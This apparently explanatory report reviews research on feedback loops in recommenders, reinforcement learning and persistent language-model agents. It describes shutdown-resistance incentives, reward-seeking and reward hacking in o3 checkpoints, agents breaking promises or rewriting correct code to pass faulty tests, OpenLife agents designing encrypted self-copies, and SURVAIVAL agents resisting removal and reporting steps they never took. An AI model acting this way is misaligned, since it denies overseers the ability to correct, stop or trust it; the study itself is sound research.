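The simplest field design compares two rankings at one moment. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's algorithmic feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants rated all the tweets in random order. They rated the algorithmic feed's tweets as angrier by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings), and as more partisan and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24 each. The political tweets in the algorithmic feed also made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the platform amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

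These audits are good evidence of what the ranking showed people, but they can't establish whether earlier clicks on hostile tweets produced that ranking, or whether reading such tweets changes what someone clicks on later.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed users' feeds directly. The study appeared in *Science* in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the opposing party or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others for a week, while control groups saw their usual feeds.

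Moving the posts down cut exposure to them by 91%, and participants felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding more of them raised exposure by 23%, and participants felt 2.48 degrees colder towards the other party. Neither change had a significant effect on engagement.

This design breaks the loop between ranking and exposure, because the extension rearranged the results regardless of what X's algorithm had learned from a participant's clicks. That makes the effect of exposure clear, but it also means the experiment can't measure how the loop would amplify that effect. The researchers took their final measurements the day after the experiment, so they couldn't tell how long the effect lasted.

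In one of their exploratory analyses, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. An algorithm that followed engagement might therefore amplify hostility mostly as a by-product of amplifying politics, which complicates the usual account of self-reinforcing hostility.

A much longer trial found smaller effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the alternatives favoured posts that showed compassion or appealed to both parties, and one added news from credible sources. On average, the five alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. One part of that index, the gap between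 people's feelings about their own party and the other one, narrowed by 1.5 degrees.

The researchers found no significant effects on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Users reported slightly worse experiences. Daily time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes, and time on X rose by 0.32 minutes.

Six months probably gave the participants' habits time to adjust. But a few thousand people can hardly change a ranking model that trains on data from millions, and the participants' friends and the people who write popular posts were still using the old rankings. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't estimate the effects of changing the feed for everyone. They plausibly expect those effects to be larger, because less polarised users would share less polarising posts and creators would adapt to the new ranking. The extension also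 worked only on desktop computers, which probably made the measured effects smaller.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that follows a loop furthest. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta had replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Puzzled by this result, Gauthier and colleagues tested the switch in both directions, randomly assigning 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

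Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching people the other way had no comparable effect, and neither change affected hostility between the parties.

The accounts people followed help explain the difference. Users who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. Those feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of similar users who had never switched. By changing whom people followed, the algorithm changed what they would see even with it off. If Facebook and Instagram users had come to follow accounts in the same way, removing the algorithm would have left much of its influence in place.

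This part of the loop runs through the list of followed accounts rather than through retraining. The evidence on feeds comes from only 599 users, and people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, if the result holds, the same feed setting can produce different data depending on what a person saw before, contrary to the assumption in *Performative Prediction*.

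None of these experiments measured ε for a whole platform, and the eventual effect could depend heavily on it. In the simple linear case, a first effect of 0.03 standard deviations would grow to 0.033 if ε were 0.1, but to 0.3 if ε were 0.9. A trial on individuals could find the same small effect in both cases.

A company could learn more by grouping its users into communities that have little contact, such as countries with different languages. It would randomly assign a ranking rule to each community, retrain each model only on that community's data, and track the results over several rounds of retraining. In the football example, the predictions rise by 0.5 hours and then by 0.25, so the ratio of the second rise to the first is ε = 0.5. Real data would be much noisier, but a ratio that stayed near one would be a good reason to limit how much each retraining could change the feed.

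## Reinforcement-learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number that scores the results, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example that shows the main terms. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

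The mouse's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Its reward is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. An episode is one complete run of the task, which here lasts a single step. A mouse that always goes right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and one that always goes left gets it with probability 0.3, so training should produce a policy of going right.

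Longer episodes also need a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. A reward of 1 at every step forever therefore adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 2 if γ is 0.5.

The same terms apply to language models. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), the policy is the set of probabilities that a model gives to possible answers, and an action is a whole answer. In the training method the paper studies, the model writes several answers to each question. A grader, usually another program, scores them, and the training software makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

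### Two loops

Reinforcement learning involves two feedback loops. In the training loop, the reward for an action changes the policy. In the deployment loop, the policy stays the same, but each action changes what the system observes next and therefore what it does next. A system can have either loop without the other.

| System | Training loop | Loop in use |
|---|---|---|
| Language model learning to give single answers | yes | no |
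| Delivery robot with a frozen policy | no | yes |
| Delivery robot that keeps learning as it works | yes | yes |
| Frozen language model giving one answer | no | no |

An assessor using Boulding's scale would probably put the first three at level three, counting the highest possible reward as the target, and the last at level two. But the first three need different kinds of oversight. If the frozen robot keeps parking in front of fire exits, correcting its reward does nothing until somebody retrains it, so the supervisor has to stop it, restrict where it can go or replace its policy. A corrected reward would eventually change the robot that keeps learning, but last month's safety test may not apply to its current policy. The language model's developer can examine each checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, before anybody uses it.

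The training loop can also leave a fault that the loop of use never corrects. In a well-known experiment that Højmark and colleagues recount in their work on graders, discussed below, an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run right, which earned the same reward in training as seeking the coin. If somebody then moves the coin, an agent with a frozen policy will run past it. Researchers still lack a principled way to predict which goals an agent will pursue in a new setting. To address this, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

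The loops are not always clearly separate. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that customers may give their next job to whichever copy of an agent completed the last one, while a platform cuts off copies that break its rules. This selection can act like training even if no copy changes its own policy, much like the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues added to their game.

### A causal test for agents

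Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They contrast a firm, which would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

An experimenter could test the mouse by usually putting the cheese on the left and running enough episodes for the mouse to learn this. The mouse passes if it switches to going left.

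Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat alone as an agent, because it does not adapt when its actions have different effects. If an electrician replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

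They treat reinforcement learning the same way. A frozen policy generally fails, because nothing in it changes when its actions start to have different effects. A frozen mouse would keep going right, and its chance of getting the cheese would fall from 0.7 to 0.3. The training process passes, because training in the changed world would produce a different policy. The result depends on whether the world changes before or after training fixes the policy.

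This test draws a useful distinction within Boulding's third level. A thermostat corrects the temperature but can't correct its method of doing so, while a system still in training can correct both its errors and its method of correcting them. An overseer can also use the test to find where a system's apparent purpose came from, which may be a training run that ended months ago.

The conclusion about frozen policies applies better to a simple robot than to a language model, though. Kenton and colleagues note that humans are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them what has changed. The same is true of a chatbot. If the user types that the heater now cools the room, a good language model will probably recommend switching it off on a cold day, with no change to its weights. A model could therefore fail the test simply because it wasn't informed of the change. Assessors would have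 to report what they told the system as well as what they changed.

Failing the test also does not make a system safe. A frozen policy that steers a lorry towards the wrong place is dangerous even if it never adapts.

### The arithmetic of resisting shutdown

An agent can have a reason to resist shutdown without doing anything to maintain itself. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it runs, and an operator orders it to shut down after the current step. If it obeys, it earns 1 and then nothing. If it prevents the shutdown, the effort costs it the reward for this step and the next, after which it earns 1 per step forever. Preventing the shutdown is therefore worth

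γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + … = γ² / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 this comes to 8.1, so resistance yields a much higher return than obedience. At γ = 0.5 it is only 0.5, so obedience yields more. The two returns are equal when γ² + γ = 1, at γ ≈ 0.62.

Episode length also matters. If γ is 0.9 but the episode has only three steps left, counting the current one, resistance earns 0.81 and obedience still earns more. With four steps left, resistance earns 1.54. Short episodes and heavy discounting are therefore a kind of safeguard, although they also make the agent worse at long tasks.

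A developer might instead give the agent a bonus for accepting shutdown. At γ = 0.9 and with no time limit, obedience is the better choice only if the bonus is more than 7.1. But uninterrupted running is worth 10 and obedience is worth 1 plus the bonus, so a bonus above 9 would give the agent a reason to get itself shut down. The safe range is fairly narrow, and it changes with the amount of reward the agent loses by resisting.

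People could repair the agent and pay for its electricity without changing this calculation, and the agent need not even know what it runs on. Its policy could be a table with two entries, one for blocking the stop command when it arrives and the other for working the rest of the time. An assessor who looked for resistance to shutdown only at the fourth level would miss it in this agent.

The calculation shows which behaviour earns the most reward, which is not necessarily the behaviour that training produces. An agent that received no stop commands in training was never rewarded for blocking one. It might still block one if it had learned a general habit of removing obstacles, but the calculation alone can't show how likely that is.

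### What the theorems prove

Two well-known results generalise the argument in opposite directions. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked how many reward functions would favour staying on. A reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation. They define an agent's power in a situation, roughly, as the reward it could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

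Suppose shutdown leads to one final state, staying on lets the agent choose among three others, and only the final state's reward matters. Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to the four states, a quarter give shutdown the highest reward, so staying on is best in the other three quarters. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that when an environment has suitable symmetries, so that one choice leaves the agent all the options another would and more, most reward functions make it optimal to keep the larger set of options.

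The theorems assume a finite environment and an optimal policy for the given reward function. Trained policies are often far from optimal, and developers don't assign rewards to outcomes at random. If a company deliberately gives the highest reward to accepting shutdown, it doesn't matter much that most other ways of assigning the same rewards would favour staying on.

Power is not always worth having either, because pursuing extra options can take an agent away from the one it will use. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* includes a counterexample in which one action gives the agent a power of 3/4 and another gives it 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

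*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action but isn't sure whether it would be good for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off before it acts. The robot's payoff equals the human's. If the human always blocks harmful actions and allows good ones, the robot never does worse by deferring, and it does strictly better when the action could be either good or harmful.

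*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the incentive to defer as

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the value of the action to the human, π(U) is the probability that the human allows it, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The robot has an incentive to defer when Δ is at least zero.

For example, suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 6, since the human blocks the bad cases. If the human judges correctly only with probability r, and the robot is confident to degree p (at least one half) that the action is good, the formula becomes

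Δ = 10(r − p).

A robot that is 60% sure would therefore defer to a human who is right 80% of the time, while one that is 90% sure would go ahead without asking them. That confidence could be quite mistaken, and the theorem offers no protection if it is. The human might also be unreliable simply because the robot has seen something the human hasn't.

The off-switch game result is consistent with the shutdown arithmetic because the agents differ. The agent that earns 1 per step has no doubt about what it should maximise, so it learns nothing useful from a human's decision. The robot in the off-switch game is unsure of its real goal and treats the decision as evidence about it. It is unclear how to train a language model to be uncertain in this way. *The Oversight Game* (2025) instead has the AI choose repeatedly between acting and asking, and the incentive to ask comes from rewards the AI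 has learned rather than doubt about the human's aims. The off-switch game is a special case with a single round.

### Reward-seeking in current models

Developers train language models with graders, and a model may learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what the grader was supposed to check. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

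Reward-seeking differs from reward-hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) illustrates the difference with an agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent was supposed to win a boat race, but it spun in circles and collected points. This was reward-hacking without reward-seeking, because the agent had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a model might seek reward without hacking it if it refrains from cheating on a programming test only because it expects the grader to notice. It would not have that reason to refrain when nobody is checking.

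When the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, reward-seeking and good intentions produce the same behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Holding a candle under a thermostat's sensor similarly separates the sensor's reading from the room's temperature, which normally agree.

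*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of a model that were given contrasting beliefs. It defines the "grader gap" as the difference in how often the two copies do a given thing. The researchers used checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In a programming task, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it couldn't finish the task without that tool.

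| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The grader gap also tended to grow over the run in 14 coding evaluations, where the conflict was over harmless style choices, although the trend varied between evaluations. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and developers, without a grader. So the training seems to have increased sensitivity to graders in particular, rather than obedience to authorities in general. To check the method, the researchers measured a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

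This is good evidence about one training run, but it doesn't show how the released o3 behaves, since the checkpoints had no safety training. As a side effect, both versions of the documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises, perhaps because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent.

In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two training runs surely differ in many ways, so both results can be right.

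Researchers disagree about how far to generalise. Meinke, who co-wrote the study, thinks current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking and blames this tendency for the Hugging Face breach, because nobody had rewarded hacking into the company during training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. The evidence so far fits the more cautious view better, since the effect was large in o3 and absent in Olmo.

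### Why traits spread in training

Training can make a trait more common even when the grader takes no account of it. Soubki and colleagues describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the answer's probability. If each answer's score stays the same, then

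change in the average of s = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together.

Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and long answers are correct 80% of the time and short ones 40%. The grader checks only correctness. One training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.1 and of each wrong one by 0.85. The share of long answers becomes

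0.5 × (0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.85) = 0.525,

so length has risen by 2.5 percentage points without earning any reward itself. The same thing could happen with a less innocent trait, such as agreeing with the user. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and rewarded only correct answers. Their equation closely tracked how much wrong suggestions came to influence the model.

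A trait that never appears can't spread in this way, however useful it would be. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward together predict its later course better than initial frequency alone. In the report's formula, a behaviour's gain in each training batch is proportional to its advantage and to how often it already occurs, so rare behaviours spread very slowly at first.

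Reward-seeking can develop even if models seldom think about graders to begin with, because a general habit can gain from every kind of training task, while a specialised trick gains from only one. For example, a trick might appear in 1% of answers and help in one environment, while a habit of working out what the grader wants appears in 0.01% and helps equally in all of them. In a single environment, the trick would become common about a hundred times sooner. If the developer divides the same amount of training among n environments, only 1/n of it reinforces the trick, so the general habit becomes common first once n exceeds about 100.

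These numbers are invented, but *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a more careful toy model. In that model, enough variety in training lets reward-seeking win out even from a very low starting point. This is awkward for developers, because varied training is also the usual remedy for an agent that has learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common in training. The framework was introduced in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They want researchers to use such measurements to compare and test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject.

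These changes happen in the training loop, so a test of the finished model may not show how they arose. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints during the training run.

### A superhuman player with nothing but a board

Game-playing programs are hard to classify both by capability level and by feedback and self-maintenance. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, and soon played better than any human. Each game was one episode, with a reward at the end for winning.

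AlphaZero had both feedback loops. In training, the results of its games changed its neural network. In a match the network was frozen, but each move changed the position and drew a reply, which affected AlphaZero's next move. It also searched many moves ahead, so in Rosenblueth and colleagues' terms its behaviour was highly predictive. It might partly pass the causal test even while frozen, since changing a rule in its search would change the moves it chose.

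Yet the program presents very little danger, because it can only choose moves on a board. Switching it off mid-game might prevent it from winning, but no legal chess move affects the power supply, so the program doesn't have the option that was worth 8.1 in the shutdown calculation.

Boulding's scale would put AlphaZero at level three, with thermostats and automatic pilots, which does not show how harmless it is. A test of playing strength would not show this either. The company frameworks handle this case easily because they start with a path to severe harm, and there is none from a chess move. The spinning boat was harmless for the same reason, though a real boat with the same policy could have sunk another boat.

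The danger depends on what an agent's actions can affect, so counting the actions wouldn't solve the problem. A Go program can choose among 361 points for its first move, while a controller with only two actions could flood a valley if one of them opened a dam. What the actions can affect may also change without further training. For example, if an engineer let a game-playing agent edit the file that records the position, the agent could win without making a good move. If it could also control the computer's other programs, it might be able to stop the one that switches it off.

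## Persistent language-model agents

A persistent agent is an AI agent that keeps a memory and continues running across tasks and sessions. Developers can build one by gradually adding software around a language model, without changing the model's weights.

Suppose a bicycle shop wants a language model to deal with its customers. At first the model is only a file on a disk. Someone runs it, a customer asks whether the shop has a certain tyre, and the model writes one answer. The customer replies that this is the wrong size, and the model can read the conversation so far and corrects itself. The shop then adds a scaffold, which is software that connects the model to the stock list. The model sends a query, the scaffold returns the result or an error message, and the model can try again.

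Next the shop adds lasting memory. The scaffold saves a note after every sale and shows the model the relevant notes later, so a mistake on Monday can change what the agent does on Friday. The shop then sets a timer that starts the agent every morning, so it checks the stock without being asked. Finally, the owner gives the agent an account, pays a commission into it for each sale, and deducts the cost of every use of the model. If the account is empty, the agent stops.

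| Step | Boulding's level | Where assessors could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Stored file | 1 | Hardly anywhere |
| Single answer | 2 | It is 3 if the boundary surrounds one step of the writing |
| Conversation | 2 or 3 | Whether a customer's complaint counts as a measurement |
| Tools that return results | 3 | Whether the results really correct the model |
| Lasting memory | 3 | Whether a system with fixed weights can learn |
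| Scheduled waking | 3 | Whether a timer makes the agent the source of its actions |
| Its own budget | 3, or 4 if it pays its way | Whether buying upkeep counts as self-maintenance |

Adding tools makes the clearest difference, because their results come from outside the model and the agent can compare them with what the customer wanted. Memory and waking leave the level at three, but they make the agent harder to supervise because the loop now runs for weeks, often with nobody watching.

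### From action back to perception

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) explains in more detail where a language model's loop is open. It starts from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or move the body to make it come true. For example, someone who expects to be holding a cup but isn't can drop the expectation or reach for the cup.

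A language model does something like the revising during training, when it adjusts its weights to predict text better. Its answers also change the world, since people publish them, follow their advice and feed them into other software. Kulveit and colleagues found in 2023 that these effects mostly didn't feed back into the training of new models, which happened only about once a year.

They expected developers to close this gap through three feedback loops, each tighter than the last. A model's published text could end up in the next model's training data, a company could train on its users' conversations, or a model could keep learning from users' responses while in use. They predicted that a tighter loop would make models more like agents and more aware of themselves. They compared this to a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and can quickly work out which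 figure is them by waving a hand. More speculatively, they predicted that models would develop a drive to change the world to fit their predictions. They ran no experiments to test either idea.

In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan objected that a language model already seems to have a closed feedback loop, because it reads back every word it produces. Kulveit agreed that the loop is closed while the model runs, but he compared it to a short-term memory that leaves no lasting record, because nothing from the loop reaches the weights.

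Lasting memory weakens this distinction because the record can persist outside the weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents whose weights were fixed but which stored feedback on their earlier work with simulated customers. Agents that used the feedback succeeded on a single attempt more often than agents that discarded it, 2.6 times as often with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as often with Claude Sonnet 5. Each task came up four times, each time in a new conversation, so the test measured learning about recurring situations, not new kinds of task. The feedback was always correct, whereas real complaints can be late, mistaken or missing.

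The missing link can therefore form without retraining. A company could verify that an agent's weights have not changed since last month's tests and still find that the agent behaves differently.

### Feedback that misleads

Returned results help only if the model responds to them in the right direction. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, checked this in six small models with up to 1.7 billion weights. When a tool call fails, the usual scaffold copies the call and the error message into the text that the model reads, then asks the model to continue. Gumaan measured how this changes the probability P that the model writes the same call again:

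G = log P(call, before the failure) − log P(same call, after the failure).

G is positive if the record of the failure makes the model less likely to repeat it. G was negative for all six models. The probability of choosing the failed call from four possible calls rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. The copied call alone accounted for 83% of the harm, because language models tend to repeat text in their context. Adding an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, since it restored the context that had produced the mistake. A short description of the failure, without the call itself, removed 76% of the effect.

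The copying was weaker in the larger of these models, so it may matter little in the much larger ones that most companies use. Still, an error made the same error more likely, which is positive feedback. This shows that a closed loop can have a goal and accurate measurements without being feedback control.

A more capable agent can respond well to feedback and still go wrong if the feedback measures the wrong thing. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues described "in-context reward hacking", in which a model with fixed weights improves its results over repeated rounds of feedback while causing harm. In one of their examples, an agent assigned to increase Twitter engagement could reread its earlier tweets and make the next ones more controversial.

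Later experiments have tested how easily bad feedback misleads a model. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mixed false test results into programming tasks. In one case, a model first wrote a correct program that passed all 16 hidden tests but failed two visible tests whose expected answers were wrong. When the model saw one of these failures, it changed the program to satisfy the faulty test, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. Both open-weight and proprietary models sometimes gave up correct programs in this way. Training on examples that contained faulty tests reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

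When an agent has lasting memory, one misleading result can affect many later decisions. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave seven models records of past actions and the feedback on them, in 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had worked before, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent recommended deep breathing to someone with a gunshot wound. Without these records, none of the models made such choices.

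Shao and colleagues wrote these memories themselves, so the percentages measure how models use misleading experience, not how often they acquire it. They therefore also followed one customer service agent through 100 simulated rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, so a safety test at round 40 would have found nothing wrong. Its behavior then changed abruptly, shortly after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. In the invented cases, telling models to treat their memories as reference only reduced the average rate of bad choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

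### OpenLife

The fullest attempt to combine all these steps is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers behind the smart contract that sold pictures. It ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. The agents had no assigned task. Each had a budget that paid for its use of a language model, and the researchers counted running out of money as death.

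The agents ran on ordinary models: two on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4. At the start of each session, the software gave the model a few text files, written in earlier sessions, about who the agent was and how it should act. The agent could rewrite these files, and background programs sorted its memories into a network of linked statements and proposed further edits. Each session therefore affected the next, although the models' weights stayed the same.

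Early on, a timer woke the first agent, sami, every five minutes, and most of its daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep. If each waking cost three cents, this schedule would cost $8.64 a day, compared with 72 cents for waking once an hour. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it.

The agents started with a fixed balance of $600 and were supposed to earn what they needed before it ran out. None of them managed to. If an agent has a balance B, spends c a day and earns r a day, and spends more than it earns, the money lasts

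B / (c − r) days.

For example, an agent that spends $15 a day and earns nothing will use up $600 in 40 days. A $5 sale every week would extend that to 42 days, while halving its spending would extend it to 80. Spending less can delay running out of money for a long time, but only an income that covers the agent's costs can prevent it.

From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. On day 79 sami published a short book of its own essays, and on day 85, in June, a stranger bought it for $5. This was the first sale, and the agent found out about it roughly a day later.

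Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the agents' failure to earn money. Their software was not yet good enough at sustained work without instructions, and agents have very few ways to make money on the internet. Websites ask for phone numbers and use puzzles to keep machines out, and the agents' mass posting drew little response. The researchers also noticed that a model that is competent at solving assigned problems is much weaker at finding the problems it would need to solve to support itself. Most capability tests supply the task, so they would miss this weakness.

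People also did much of the maintenance. They opened accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for, while a seventh agent edited the code under human supervision. The six agents maintained themselves a little by the persistence test, mostly by saving and waiting, but they would not have lasted long if people had withdrawn their support.

It is harder to tell how much the agents were trying to survive of their own accord. OpenClaw, the open-source software they ran on, came with an instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power. In late April the researchers deleted this instruction. They also told the agents that they were artificial life in the real world, and changed the transcript labels "assistant" and "user" to "self" and "other". After these changes, the number of unprompted messages (those the agents sent when nobody had written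 to them for 15 minutes) rose steeply.

Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate spontaneous behaviour from the effects of the new wording. They also changed other parts of the system during the run, and the agents could come across descriptions of the experiment online. A model that reads a description of itself as a living thing may write about survival simply because that fits the description.

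The agents planned for their own continuation by designing a scheme in which an encrypted copy of an agent could move elsewhere once the group agreed that its host computer had failed. The researchers saw no attempts to seize resources or get around containment. However, people controlled the money and could halt any agent, so this is weak evidence about what such agents would do with less supervision.

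### Whether a language model can be an agent

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that language models are not autonomous agents, using three conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out in 2009. It finds that the models lack individuality, one of these conditions, because people build and maintain them and nothing a model does helps to produce it. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the weights, the text or the hardware, though the hardware works the same way whatever the model is processing.

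Language models also fail the condition of normativity. Developers choose the error that training reduces, and bad answers don't put a model at risk of breaking down. Language models partly fail the condition of interactional asymmetry. A model on its own only responds to prompts, but Barandiaran and Almendros accept that memory, planning and tools can let an agent influence its own course to some extent.

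OpenLife was partly an attempt to meet these conditions. The timer and the rewritable files make its agents more active than a chatbot. The budget was meant to give them a standard of their own, since an agent that spent badly would not survive. But the researchers decided that an empty account meant death, whereas no one can exempt a bacterium from needing food. When the agents couldn't earn enough, the researchers gave them an allowance.

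Masumori and colleagues also report that the agents became individuals. They measured how well the agents' undirected writing fell into separate groups by subject and behaviour. The separation grew from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, which is good evidence that the agents came to write about different things. Barandiaran and Almendros use "individuality" to mean that a system produces or at least sustains itself, and agents can differ from one another without doing either. Masumori and colleagues don't claim that their agents are autopoietic, so the two papers disagree less than their vocabulary suggests.

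Other definitions are much easier to satisfy. The philosopher Luciano Floridi requires only that a system can act without outside control, a view Barandiaran and Almendros criticise as too liberal. Floridi describes models like GPT as having agency without intelligence. By his definition, the bicycle shop's system probably becomes an agent once it has tools and a timer.

The choice of definition doesn't change how the system will affect the shop's stock, but it may change what an assessor looks for. An assessor who takes individuality seriously will ask what keeps the agent running and find that it depends on money from the owner's bank account, which is useful to know if someone ever has to stop the agent quickly.

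### SURVAIVAL

An agent that depends on people for everything may still act to avoid shutdown. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 15 models from six developers. It defines self-preservation by what the agent does, regardless of its reason.

Each scenario gives the agent a job, some simulated tools and a problem that involves the agent itself. For example, an agent in a hospital pharmacy has to file a safety report about its own faulty dose checks, and the report will lead to the agent's removal. A simulated person leaves the decision to the agent. The 142 scenarios consist of 46 basic ones and 96 variants that each weaken one of eight pressures, such as how much the agent stands to lose or whether its work will be covered without it. One language model judged the agent's behaviour in each episode, and a fixed rule checked the record of tool calls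 for the necessary step.

The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. In 70% of those, the necessary step never happened. Self-preservation rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the basic scenarios, agents resisted most often when they had to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69% of episodes. Their rate of resistance was near the middle when they had to accept shutdown, the decision that earlier research had studied most.

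Agents' messages did not reliably match their actions. In 43% of self-preservation cases, the agent promised or reported a step it never took, so a supervisor who read only the conversation would have thought it had complied.

The size of the agent's loss mattered more than any other pressure. When a scenario replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the necessary step fell from 24% to 12%. The share in which the agent cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. Assuring the agent that its work would be covered halved the cases in which it cited the task but didn't change the number in which it cited its own fate.

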